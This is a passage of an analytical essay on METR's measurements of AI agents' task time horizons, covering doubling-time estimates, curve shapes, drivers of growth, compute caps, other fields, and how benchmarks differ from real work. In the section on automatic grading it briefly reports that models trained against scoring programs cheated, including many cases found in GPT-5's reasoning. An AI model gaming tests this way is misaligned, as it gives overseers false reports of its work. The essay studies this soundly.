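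METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but this is weak reassurance because the interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, some in revised form. Replacing about a third of the suite shifted the estimate by 34 days.

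METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have required major changes to their scaffolds. It combined their old horizons with the new estimates and fitted a line to them all, so the doubling time since 2019 stayed the same. However, the points fit the line slightly less closely, as they would if growth had sped up partway through.

All six January estimates also slightly exaggerate growth because of a fitting mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March. Cutting the newest models' horizons by 20% removes about a third of a doubling from the seven or eight since 2023, so the 131-day doubling time should be perhaps 5% longer.

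### The shape of the curve

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. A linear trend adds the same number of minutes every year. In a hyperbolic trend, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

The linear trend fails because a straight line from almost nothing in early 2019 to one hour in February 2025 would have given GPT-4 a horizon of about 40 minutes in March 2023, more than ten times its measured value. The result for the hyperbolic curve is less certain because the comparison ends in March 2025, before most of the fast growth. It shows that horizons were not accelerating steadily up to then, but not whether they have done so since.

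METR also rejected a logistic trend, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. It acknowledges that the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels off. The good exponential fit is therefore no evidence that growth will continue.

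An analyst can tell steady growth from a speed-up by fitting a trend line to the early models alone and checking whether it predicts the later ones. If growth is steady, the line will predict them. If the growth rate rose once, perhaps because developers adopted a new training method, the points will form two straight segments on a logarithmic scale. If growth keeps accelerating, each doubling will take less time than the one before.

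The data suggest that the horizon began growing faster at some point after 2023. The doubling-time interval for models since 2023 on TH1.1, 107 to 161 days, lies just below the interval for all models on TH1, 162 to 223 days. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also became about twice as fast in early 2024, so the speed-up is unlikely to be only a quirk of METR's tasks.

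There is much less evidence that the rate is still rising. If anything, growth may be slowing, since the estimated doubling time went from 89 days on TH1.1 to 110 days in the latest update, but the two estimates use different tasks. A single new model wouldn't settle the matter either. Forecasts based on doubling times of 89 and 131 days differ by a factor of 2.5 after a year, whereas METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. Jonas Moss reanalyzed METR's data in February 2026 and concluded that it can't distinguish between trajectories.

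The recent speed-up looks weaker in the 80% horizons. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that these horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. This pattern could mean the fast growth was temporary. It could also be partly an effect of the fitting method, because a strong agent's failures on very short tasks lengthen its 50% horizon and shorten its 80% horizon.

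The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes may also have exaggerated the speed-up, since a model needs only a small improvement to cross it. The leading models crossed most of it between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when horizons doubled about every 82 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, they doubled about every 113 days. Each rate rests on only two models and is very rough, but 113 days is still much shorter than the original seven months, so the flat stretch can't explain the whole speed-up.

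### Errors in the human times

The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler measured how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the doubling time. That uncertainty came from failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and task lengths estimated without a successful baseline. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3.

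In the trend equation, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes a but not T. Only errors that differ between short and long tasks can change T.

METR may have introduced an error of that kind by giving the harder tasks to its stronger baseliners. The long tasks would then take an ordinary baseliner longer than their labels suggest, so the newest models' horizons should be longer relative to the old models', and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's. If the long tasks' labels were too short by a factor of two, the trend since 2023 would contain one more doubling than the current seven or eight, and the doubling time would fall by about an eighth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias but has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

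Errors in the estimated times for short tasks can also distort the measured growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software problems with human estimates of difficulty, they found exponential growth with an even shorter doubling time. They suggested that the time estimates for the easier problems may have been too low, which would make weak models' horizons too short and growth appear faster than it was.

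In METR's suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. METR's March analysis suggests that the longest time labels are too high on average, which would make growth look faster than it is, while the bias in assigning baseliners would make it look slower. Nobody has measured their combined effect. The choice of tasks still seems to matter more than how people are timed, since the change from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened one doubling time by a fifth.

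### What has driven the growth

Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons to agents that reason and use tools better, make fewer mistakes and adapt when something goes wrong. Developers made these improvements in several ways at once, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The most obvious explanation is training compute. *METR Time Horizons* reports Whitfill and colleagues' (2025) finding that compute and time horizons had historically grown at the same rate, three- to fourfold a year. The match is suggestive, but algorithms were improving during the same years, so it doesn't show how much horizons would have grown from compute alone. The match also ended in 2024, when horizons began growing about tenfold a year while the cost of compute, according to the essay, rose no faster than before.

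Algorithms have also improved. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing model size against the amount of training data. Developers can make each improvement only once, so further progress takes more research effort.

Reinforcement learning is the leading explanation for the speed-up since 2024. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Software also scores nearly all of METR's tasks in TH1 and TH1.1, so reinforcement learning should raise these horizons more than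 it raises ability at work that no program can check.

Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the best measured horizon that month was GPT-5's, at a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

*METR Time Horizons* argued that this source of growth would soon weaken. A developer can easily multiply its reinforcement learning compute by ten while that is a tiny share of its total compute, but once the share is large, another tenfold increase requires far more chips. The essay therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. As of November 2026, the estimated doubling time was 3.6 months, with no sign of a slowdown.

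Developers can also let a model do more computation on each attempt, for example by having it write out longer reasoning before it acts. *METR Time Horizons* cites Toby Ord's argument that this has been the main driver of recent gains, along with a reply by Greenblatt, and predicts that growth will soon return to its earlier rate if Ord is right. Extra computation makes every attempt more expensive, so developers can't keep multiplying it indefinitely unless the cost of each operation falls.

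Scaffolds appear to have contributed less, at least in METR's tests. When METR compared its old and new test software on the TH1 tasks, the largest changes in time horizon were a rise from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a fall from 9.2 to 6 minutes for GPT-4o. Each is roughly half a doubling, or about two months of growth at the current pace, and some of it was random variation. Both setups were general-purpose, so a scaffold designed for a particular model might add more.

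The newest possible cause is AI's help with AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help.

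If horizons were also growing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, they would now be doubling about every 50 days, but METR's latest estimate is about every 100 days. The two findings could still be compatible, because the assessment used internal data from one company, while the horizon trend covers public models and averages over a longer period. Outsiders can't easily resolve the difference because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

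### What a limit on compute would do

A cap that stopped training compute from growing would remove only one source of longer horizons. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons double about 3.3 times a year. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, it doubles 1.8 times. Suppose each doubling of compute doubles the horizon, as the match before 2024 would suggest if compute alone had caused the growth in horizons. By this rough estimate, the other sources supply the remaining 1.5 doublings a year.

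The next table shows what these assumptions imply if training runs get no larger than today's largest. A fourfold increase would take the horizon from about a working week to about a working month.

| What happens to the other sources of growth | Doubling time | Time for a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, growth continues as now | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Cap, and they continue unchanged | about 8 months | about 16 months |
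| Cap, and they slow by half | about 16 months | about 31 months |
| Cap, and they double in speed | about 4 months | about 8 months |

The other sources might slow because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many algorithmic improvements help only when developers train larger models. Algorithmic progress could then be much slower under a cap. Davidson adds that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but not the claim that it will become one later.

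The other sources might speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, modelled whether progress could keep accelerating with the amount of compute and the number of human researchers fixed. In the model, AI would have to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, because the tasks that still needed people would otherwise limit progress. It would also have to need less compute for each task, or the fixed stock of chips would be spread over too many tasks.

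Progress accelerates in the model if each doubling of cumulative research effort produces more than one doubling on both measures. Tadepalli estimated this return at 3.45 for the share of tasks, using METR's horizon trend, and at 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations. The result depended mostly on how quickly efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold.

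That 49% is not the probability that a cap would fail, because Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. It counts only the chips that run AI researchers as compute. A cap would create a shortage of training compute, which makes acceleration less likely. But under a cap on training, developers could still add chips to run AI researchers, and the model holds the number of those chips fixed.

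The level of the cap also matters. If it allowed training runs ten times larger than today's, developers whose compute grew 3.5-fold a year would reach it in about 22 months. At the current doubling time, horizons would be about 70 times longer by then. Even with a cap at today's level, horizons would keep growing because of the other sources. On the assumptions behind the table's second row, regulators would have to cut the permitted compute almost threefold every year to hold new models' horizons steady. Even then, models trained before the cap could improve through better scaffolds and more computation per attempt.

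## Whether software horizons carry over to other kinds of work

Treating the time horizon as a sign of general capability assumes that results on METR's mostly software tasks carry over to other fields. Horizons differ in length between fields, but they plausibly grow at the same rate in most of the work that researchers have measured. However, researchers have measured little work that a computer can't score. Models' results on different tests also tend to rise together, though this may be due more to how developers train models than to any single underlying ability.

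### How long horizons are in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses existing benchmarks in other fields, public scores for leading models, and estimates of how long the questions take people. Most public scores are a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of METR's usual curve. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its own tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and found the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score. If a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard questions, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. When METR tested the single-score method on its own tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%.

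The estimates of human time were rougher. Thomas Kwa of METR attempted 28 questions from a mathematics benchmark against the clock and got 24 right. For easy, medium and hard programming puzzles, Kwa used 8, 20 and 40 minutes, which are typical times when practising for job interviews. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations.

At the time, leading models had horizons of about 100 minutes on METR's tasks. On contest mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming puzzles, their horizons ranged from 50 minutes to more than 200. On two benchmarks of computer use, OSWorld and WebArena, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on METR's tasks, about one to two and a half minutes.

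Horizons in mathematics and software match less closely than they appear to from these numbers. When many people fail a question, METR divides the time for that question by the share who succeed. The result is the total time you would expect to spend asking one person after another until somebody solved it. A 24-minute contest question that one person in ten can solve therefore counts as a four-hour task. METR did not adjust its own tasks this way, and warned that this may make the software horizons too short by comparison. The horizons in the two fields are in the same broad range, but the data can't support a finer comparison.

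*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced 108 computer-use tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim through an outdated company portal, find the right amount among messy receipts, and respond to an email that arrives halfway through and changes what it should do. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks. On the older OSWorld tasks, which take people about two minutes, the same model scored 83.5%.

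These two scores give a rough estimate of the horizon. If every task in each set had that set's median length, a logistic curve through both points would cross 50% at about 16 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, more than 40 times as long. The comparison is crude, since the two sets differ in more than length and the figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but there is no sign that computer use has caught up.

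But the reasons agents fail seem to have changed. In the original OSWorld research, more than 75% of a sample of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so better vision might have closed much of the gap. On the new tasks, agents handle individual clicks and commands well, but they have problems that better vision alone can't fix. They forget constraints, miss information that arrives while they are working, and guess when they should ask the user. They spend less than 7% of their budget finding and repairing their own mistakes, and they complete almost none of the longest workflows.

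### Whether horizons grow at the same pace

If horizons grow at the same rate in every field, a field with a shorter horizon trails by a fixed amount of time. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would be about two years behind software, which is METR's estimate of the lag. If growth rates differ, the gap widens quickly. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

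Cybersecurity provides a separate test, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons there with its own tasks. Agents must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example by attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons at 80% success, with each agent limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon under those conditions was 16 minutes. AISI also used METR's software results to calculate a doubling time for horizons at 80% success, to compare with its own.

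| Field | Success rate | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks, since 2024 | 50% | about 4 months | METR |
| Practice papers for a US mathematics contest | 50% | about 3 months | METR |
| Science questions, mathematics and programming, overall range | 50% | 2 to 6 months | METR |
| Tesla's self-driving software | 50% | about 20 months | METR |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | AISI |
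| Cybersecurity, late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | AISI |

METR found that time horizons for computer use doubled at a rate similar to those in the other fields, except self-driving. Newer results are consistent with this, since an increase from between one and two and a half minutes in March 2025 to roughly 16 minutes in June 2026 would take a doubling every four to five and a half months.

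AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months three months later. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit on tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

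The similar doubling times, 4.7 and 4.2 months, are good evidence that METR's trend doesn't depend on its particular tasks. They are much weaker evidence about fields far from software, because hacking is largely reading and writing code, and METR's own suite already includes cybersecurity.

Tesla's cars are the clearest exception, but the data are unusual. METR used reports submitted by drivers and counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. Drivers may switch the system on only in conditions they expect it to handle. METR also thought that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of Tesla. The slow growth may therefore be specific to Tesla, though it could also be that progress is slower when a machine has to act in the physical world.

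METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But researchers build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and benchmarks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. Computer use was the only field in the comparison with short horizons, and one case can't show whether horizons in such fields usually grow as fast as in others. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

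### Answers without written reasoning

Models usually write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers can also make them answer at once to measure how much reasoning they can do internally, where nobody can read it. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, measured horizons under this restriction. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

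In September the same team tested GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) That whole range is above the forecast for 2028, and its middle is close to the forecast for 2030. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Longer written reasoning may explain much of the earlier gains in METR's horizons, but it can't explain an improvement in answers given without any.

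The size of the jump is hard to establish because Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but it was too flat for a reliable estimate. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. A reader objected that the scores were invented, and the team agreed that it needed real tasks of that length. The estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours depending on the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9 minutes. This is probably too low because it excludes the tasks Astra does best, but it still exceeds the forecast for 2028.

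Astra's results also show how much a single model's horizon varies between benchmarks. The team could estimate separate horizons for 16 benchmarks, eight of which appear here.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 15 seconds | 7 to 25 seconds |
| Crosswords | 28 seconds | 23 to 34 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
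| Sudoku | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 5.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| Competition mathematics | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |
| Linguistics puzzles | 32 minutes | 17 minutes to 1.5 hours |
| Spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions | 2.6 hours | 1.7 to 4.8 hours |

The longest horizon is about 600 times the shortest, even though all the tasks are done on a computer and the method is the same throughout. A single pooled figure for Astra therefore depends heavily on how many grid puzzles and how many mathematics problems the team included.

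Progress since GPT-5.5 was widespread but just as uneven. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher. Scores rose from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2 but only from 25% to 31% on Sudoku.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which condenses a model's results into one number, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would reward models that happened to take the easy ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that gets around this:

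expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's calculation. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how sharply a benchmark separates models. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21.

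Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. If one model does much better than another on the tests they share, Epoch can infer how hard the remaining tests are from which of the two took them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because a score near zero or 100% gives little information about its capability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

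METR's curve has almost the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of D. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, so the agreement between the two measures is informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon using about 60% of the models, then tested it on the others. The line explained 85% of the variation. Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software problems, predicted METR's software horizons worse than guessing the average would have.

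When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch's *FAQ*. But agreeing with METR's benchmark doesn't mean the index reflects performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally.

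### What a common factor proves

The 85% partly reflects the passage of time. Height and vocabulary are closely related among children aged 3 to 15, but much less so among eight-year-olds. Similarly, METR's horizons cover models from GPT-2 to those released in 2025, and Epoch AI warns that models so far apart in age will rank the same way on almost any test. A tougher check would compare models released within a few months of each other.

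Epoch's other figures suggest that the common factor is real but explains only part of the variation in scores. Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The drop is small, although the same objection about release dates applies to both figures. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This combination accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively.

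The next combination was barely distinguishable from noise, but it made sense. Models scored highly on it if they were good at acting as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all Claude models. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Some Claude models beat the prediction on a coding benchmark and fell short on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. This looks like the result of Anthropic and Google choosing to train for different things.

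Epoch offers two explanations for the large common factor. A deep ability may govern performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so that improving it makes a model better at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way.

If models' skills rest on one deep ability, software horizons should track capability even in fields that no developer has trained for. If the abilities are separate, the horizons track other fields only while developers keep spending on those fields too, and a company that worked only on coding could double its models' software horizon without making them any better at law. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence that the abilities are separate, and sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on training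 data for particular industries, but adds that such training might also generalise well. Settling the question would require testing models on a task unlike anything in their training, and outsiders don't know what that training contained.

The results on computer use and puzzles are consistent with software horizons carrying over only partly to other kinds of work. Astra improved on most benchmarks at once, as we would expect if they relied on a shared ability, but the gains were so uneven that a single number leaves out much of what changed.

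### Whether human time can measure difficulty

All these comparisons assume that an hour of human work means something similar in different fields. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay from 2025, disputes this. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that doesn't make Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult for unrelated reasons, so the hours they take don't measure their difficulty on a common scale.

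The essay also proposes a sanity check. People are our best example of capable agents, so a good measure of agency should help explain how they differ. Yet it is hard to see how Isaac Newton's unusual productivity could be due to a longer time horizon. One commenter replied that this asks too much, because AI systems may have entirely different bottlenecks from people. Working memory explains a lot about differences in human intelligence, but it might explain almost nothing among aliens who all had plenty of it. That reply seems right and weakens the sanity check, but it doesn't answer the point about Shannon and Amundsen.

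METR replies that the link between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is has to be checked in each field. It expects the link to hold where a longer task means more steps that all have to go right. METR tests this with the slope of the fitted curve. If doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models, METR considers the link too weak and leaves the benchmark out of its main analysis.

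A time horizon is useful only if models fail more often on longer tasks, and for questions about videos this relationship is weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would give it a meaningless horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. To test whether irrelevant footage was hiding the true relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant segments. The length of those segments made no clear difference to accuracy, perhaps because a question about a long video may need only two or three facts from it.

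Independent work supports METR's results on the kinds of tasks METR studied. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard tasks are for models using only which models passed them. On METR's tasks, a straight line between this difficulty and the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation. They then used the line to predict human times for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The line explained 45% of the variation, and 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the real time. But they left out every challenge that no model had solved, which removed some of the most likely exceptions. They also predicted times for tasks from 44 occupations but had no exact human times to check them against, so their successful tests were all in software and security.

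SWE-Lancer is harder for METR to explain because it is a software benchmark. Its tasks are real freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid. More expensive jobs should take longer and so be harder for a model, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with price. This surprised METR because the skills involved seem close to those in its own tasks. In January 2026, one of METR's main authors wrote for the organization that the result was still unexplained.

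This result can be read in two ways, because a job's price doesn't measure how long it takes. Clients may pay according to urgency or how much they care about a feature, so price would be a poor guide to hours and the result wouldn't affect METR's measure. Or the expensive jobs may really take longer without being harder for o1, and the link between task length and difficulty would then fail in the field where METR's evidence is strongest. Timing engineers on a sample of the jobs would help decide between these readings. METR advises against calculating a horizon from the prices and suggests reporting what share of the money a model earns.

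The slope check makes METR's measure more defensible, but it also limits what the comparison across fields can prove. It excludes any field where human time doesn't predict difficulty, so such a field can't appear as an exception to the trend. The finding that horizons grow exponentially in every field therefore covers only fields where a horizon makes sense, and nobody has shown that these include scientific discovery or political persuasion.

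## Whether benchmark horizons match real work and judgement

Even within software, benchmark tasks differ from everyday work in ways that could make measured horizons too optimistic. In real projects, instructions leave things out, and often no program can check the result. Figures from OpenAI's and Google's internal work suggest that agents' horizons there are 30 to 40 times shorter than benchmarks imply, though part of that gap probably comes from measuring human time differently. Benchmark horizons still show how fast agents are improving at real work if the gap stays the same size, but not if it is widening.

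### How suite tasks differ from jobs

Kwa and colleagues built each task around a piece of work that a person can finish within a time limit. The agent receives any files it needs and instructions ranging from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. It can do the whole task by typing commands and editing text, and a program scores what it submits. People had completed every task in TH1 at least once.

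Work in the middle of a larger project usually requires much more context than benchmark tasks do. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a maintainer fixing a bug in a software package remembers earlier bugs in it, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair, none of which is in the bug report. When METR gave agents issues from its own code, they did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as predicted from the times of contractors, who were new to the code and took much longer. METR's horizons therefore seem to hold for this kind of work only if task length is measured by how long a newcomer would take.

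Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, contrasts benchmark tasks, which are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, with much of what people do at work. Nathan Witkin makes a related complaint in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. People who share the graph often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but that doesn't follow if the tasks are unrealistic.

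METR tried to measure this problem by giving its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks a messiness score. Staff checked each task for 16 features that make real work harder, such as an unfamiliar situation, a resource that the agent can use up, or a need to coordinate in real time, and gave it one point for each. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

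Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. If the effect stayed linear, going from the average task to a research paper would lower the success rate by 47 to 96 percentage points. That is a long extrapolation from the models of 2023 to early 2025, but it shows that the suite could be missing much of the difficulty of research.

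The best early evidence that messiness lowers time horizons without slowing their growth comes from Kwa and colleagues, who split their tasks into a messier group and a cleaner one. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 percentage points in both groups since early 2023. However, even the messier tasks are tidy compared with research. METR also designed its checks to detect large differences in trend, and it did not rule out meaningfully slower growth on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

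### What automatic grading leaves out

A program that can score a benchmark task can also score practice attempts during reinforcement learning. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but a developer can train on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of late 2025. A developer could train a model on problems in cybersecurity and machine learning, two of the suite's main topics. Passing one or two more of the 14 tasks would noticeably lengthen the model's horizon.

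Developers train models on code because customers pay for coding agents, so time horizons can grow faster than a model's other abilities even if no one is gaming the measure. The horizon remains informative about other work to the extent that this training also improves the model's judgement.

Training against a scoring program can also teach a model to satisfy the program without doing the job. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. METR can correct a run's score when it notices cheating, but it can't correct for solutions that pass the tests without cheating and still aren't good enough to use.

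A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer either merges into the main version or rejects. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a March 2026 METR note reporting that maintainers would not merge many pull requests that pass the tests in SWE-bench. The tests check whether the code behaves correctly, but a maintainer also has to consider whether other people will be able to read, extend and maintain it for years.

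Even a modest rejection rate has a large effect on the horizon. If reviewers reject one in five passing solutions, whatever the task's length, an agent must pass the tests 62.5% of the time to have half its work accepted. For an agent with a slope of 0.6, this cuts a 50% horizon of 12 hours to about five. Its 80% horizon falls to zero, because even an agent that passed every test would have only 80% of its work accepted. If the rejection rate is the same for every model, 50% horizons shrink by a roughly constant factor and the doubling time barely changes. But if models are improving faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code, the rejection rate rises and growth in the test-based horizon overstates progress.

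### Whether agents save people time

Another way to test the benchmarks is to see whether people get more done with AI. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that timed experienced open-source developers at work. AI tools made them 19% slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's research. The best measured horizon early that year was about an hour, so a model could do well on METR's suite and still slow a skilled person down. This may be partly because developers who know their code well have less to gain from an assistant that doesn't.

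That result describes early-2025 tools and no longer holds. METR's follow-up, which the 2026 *Progress Report* summarises, suggests that newer models speed developers up materially, but METR no longer trusts the trial's design to measure the speed-up. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The study therefore lost many of the tasks where AI helps most, and the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data. Many developers had also begun running agents on several tasks at once, so time per task no longer showed how much they got done.

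METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design. Every participant worked on the same problem, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants did not have to work without AI and could not choose which tasks to include. METR counted only active human time, up to eight hours, and excluded time spent waiting for an agent. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

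The pilot is good evidence that progress between models helps people as well as raising benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence about messy work, because a script's running time is easy to measure and an agent can keep changing the script until it runs faster. The design would work equally well for a task that experts have to grade, such as planning a series of experiments, and the result would be more informative.

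### Tests of judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But it also quotes a more favourable assessment from METR, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

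Both statements could be true if a design can meet METR's standard without being good enough for the staff to use. METR's wording is the better guide because it comes from the people who did the scoring and compares models over time. It shows that models have improved at work scored by people rather than by a program. It doesn't show whether they improved as fast as their software horizons grew, since a change in verbal rating can't be converted into a number of doublings in time horizon.

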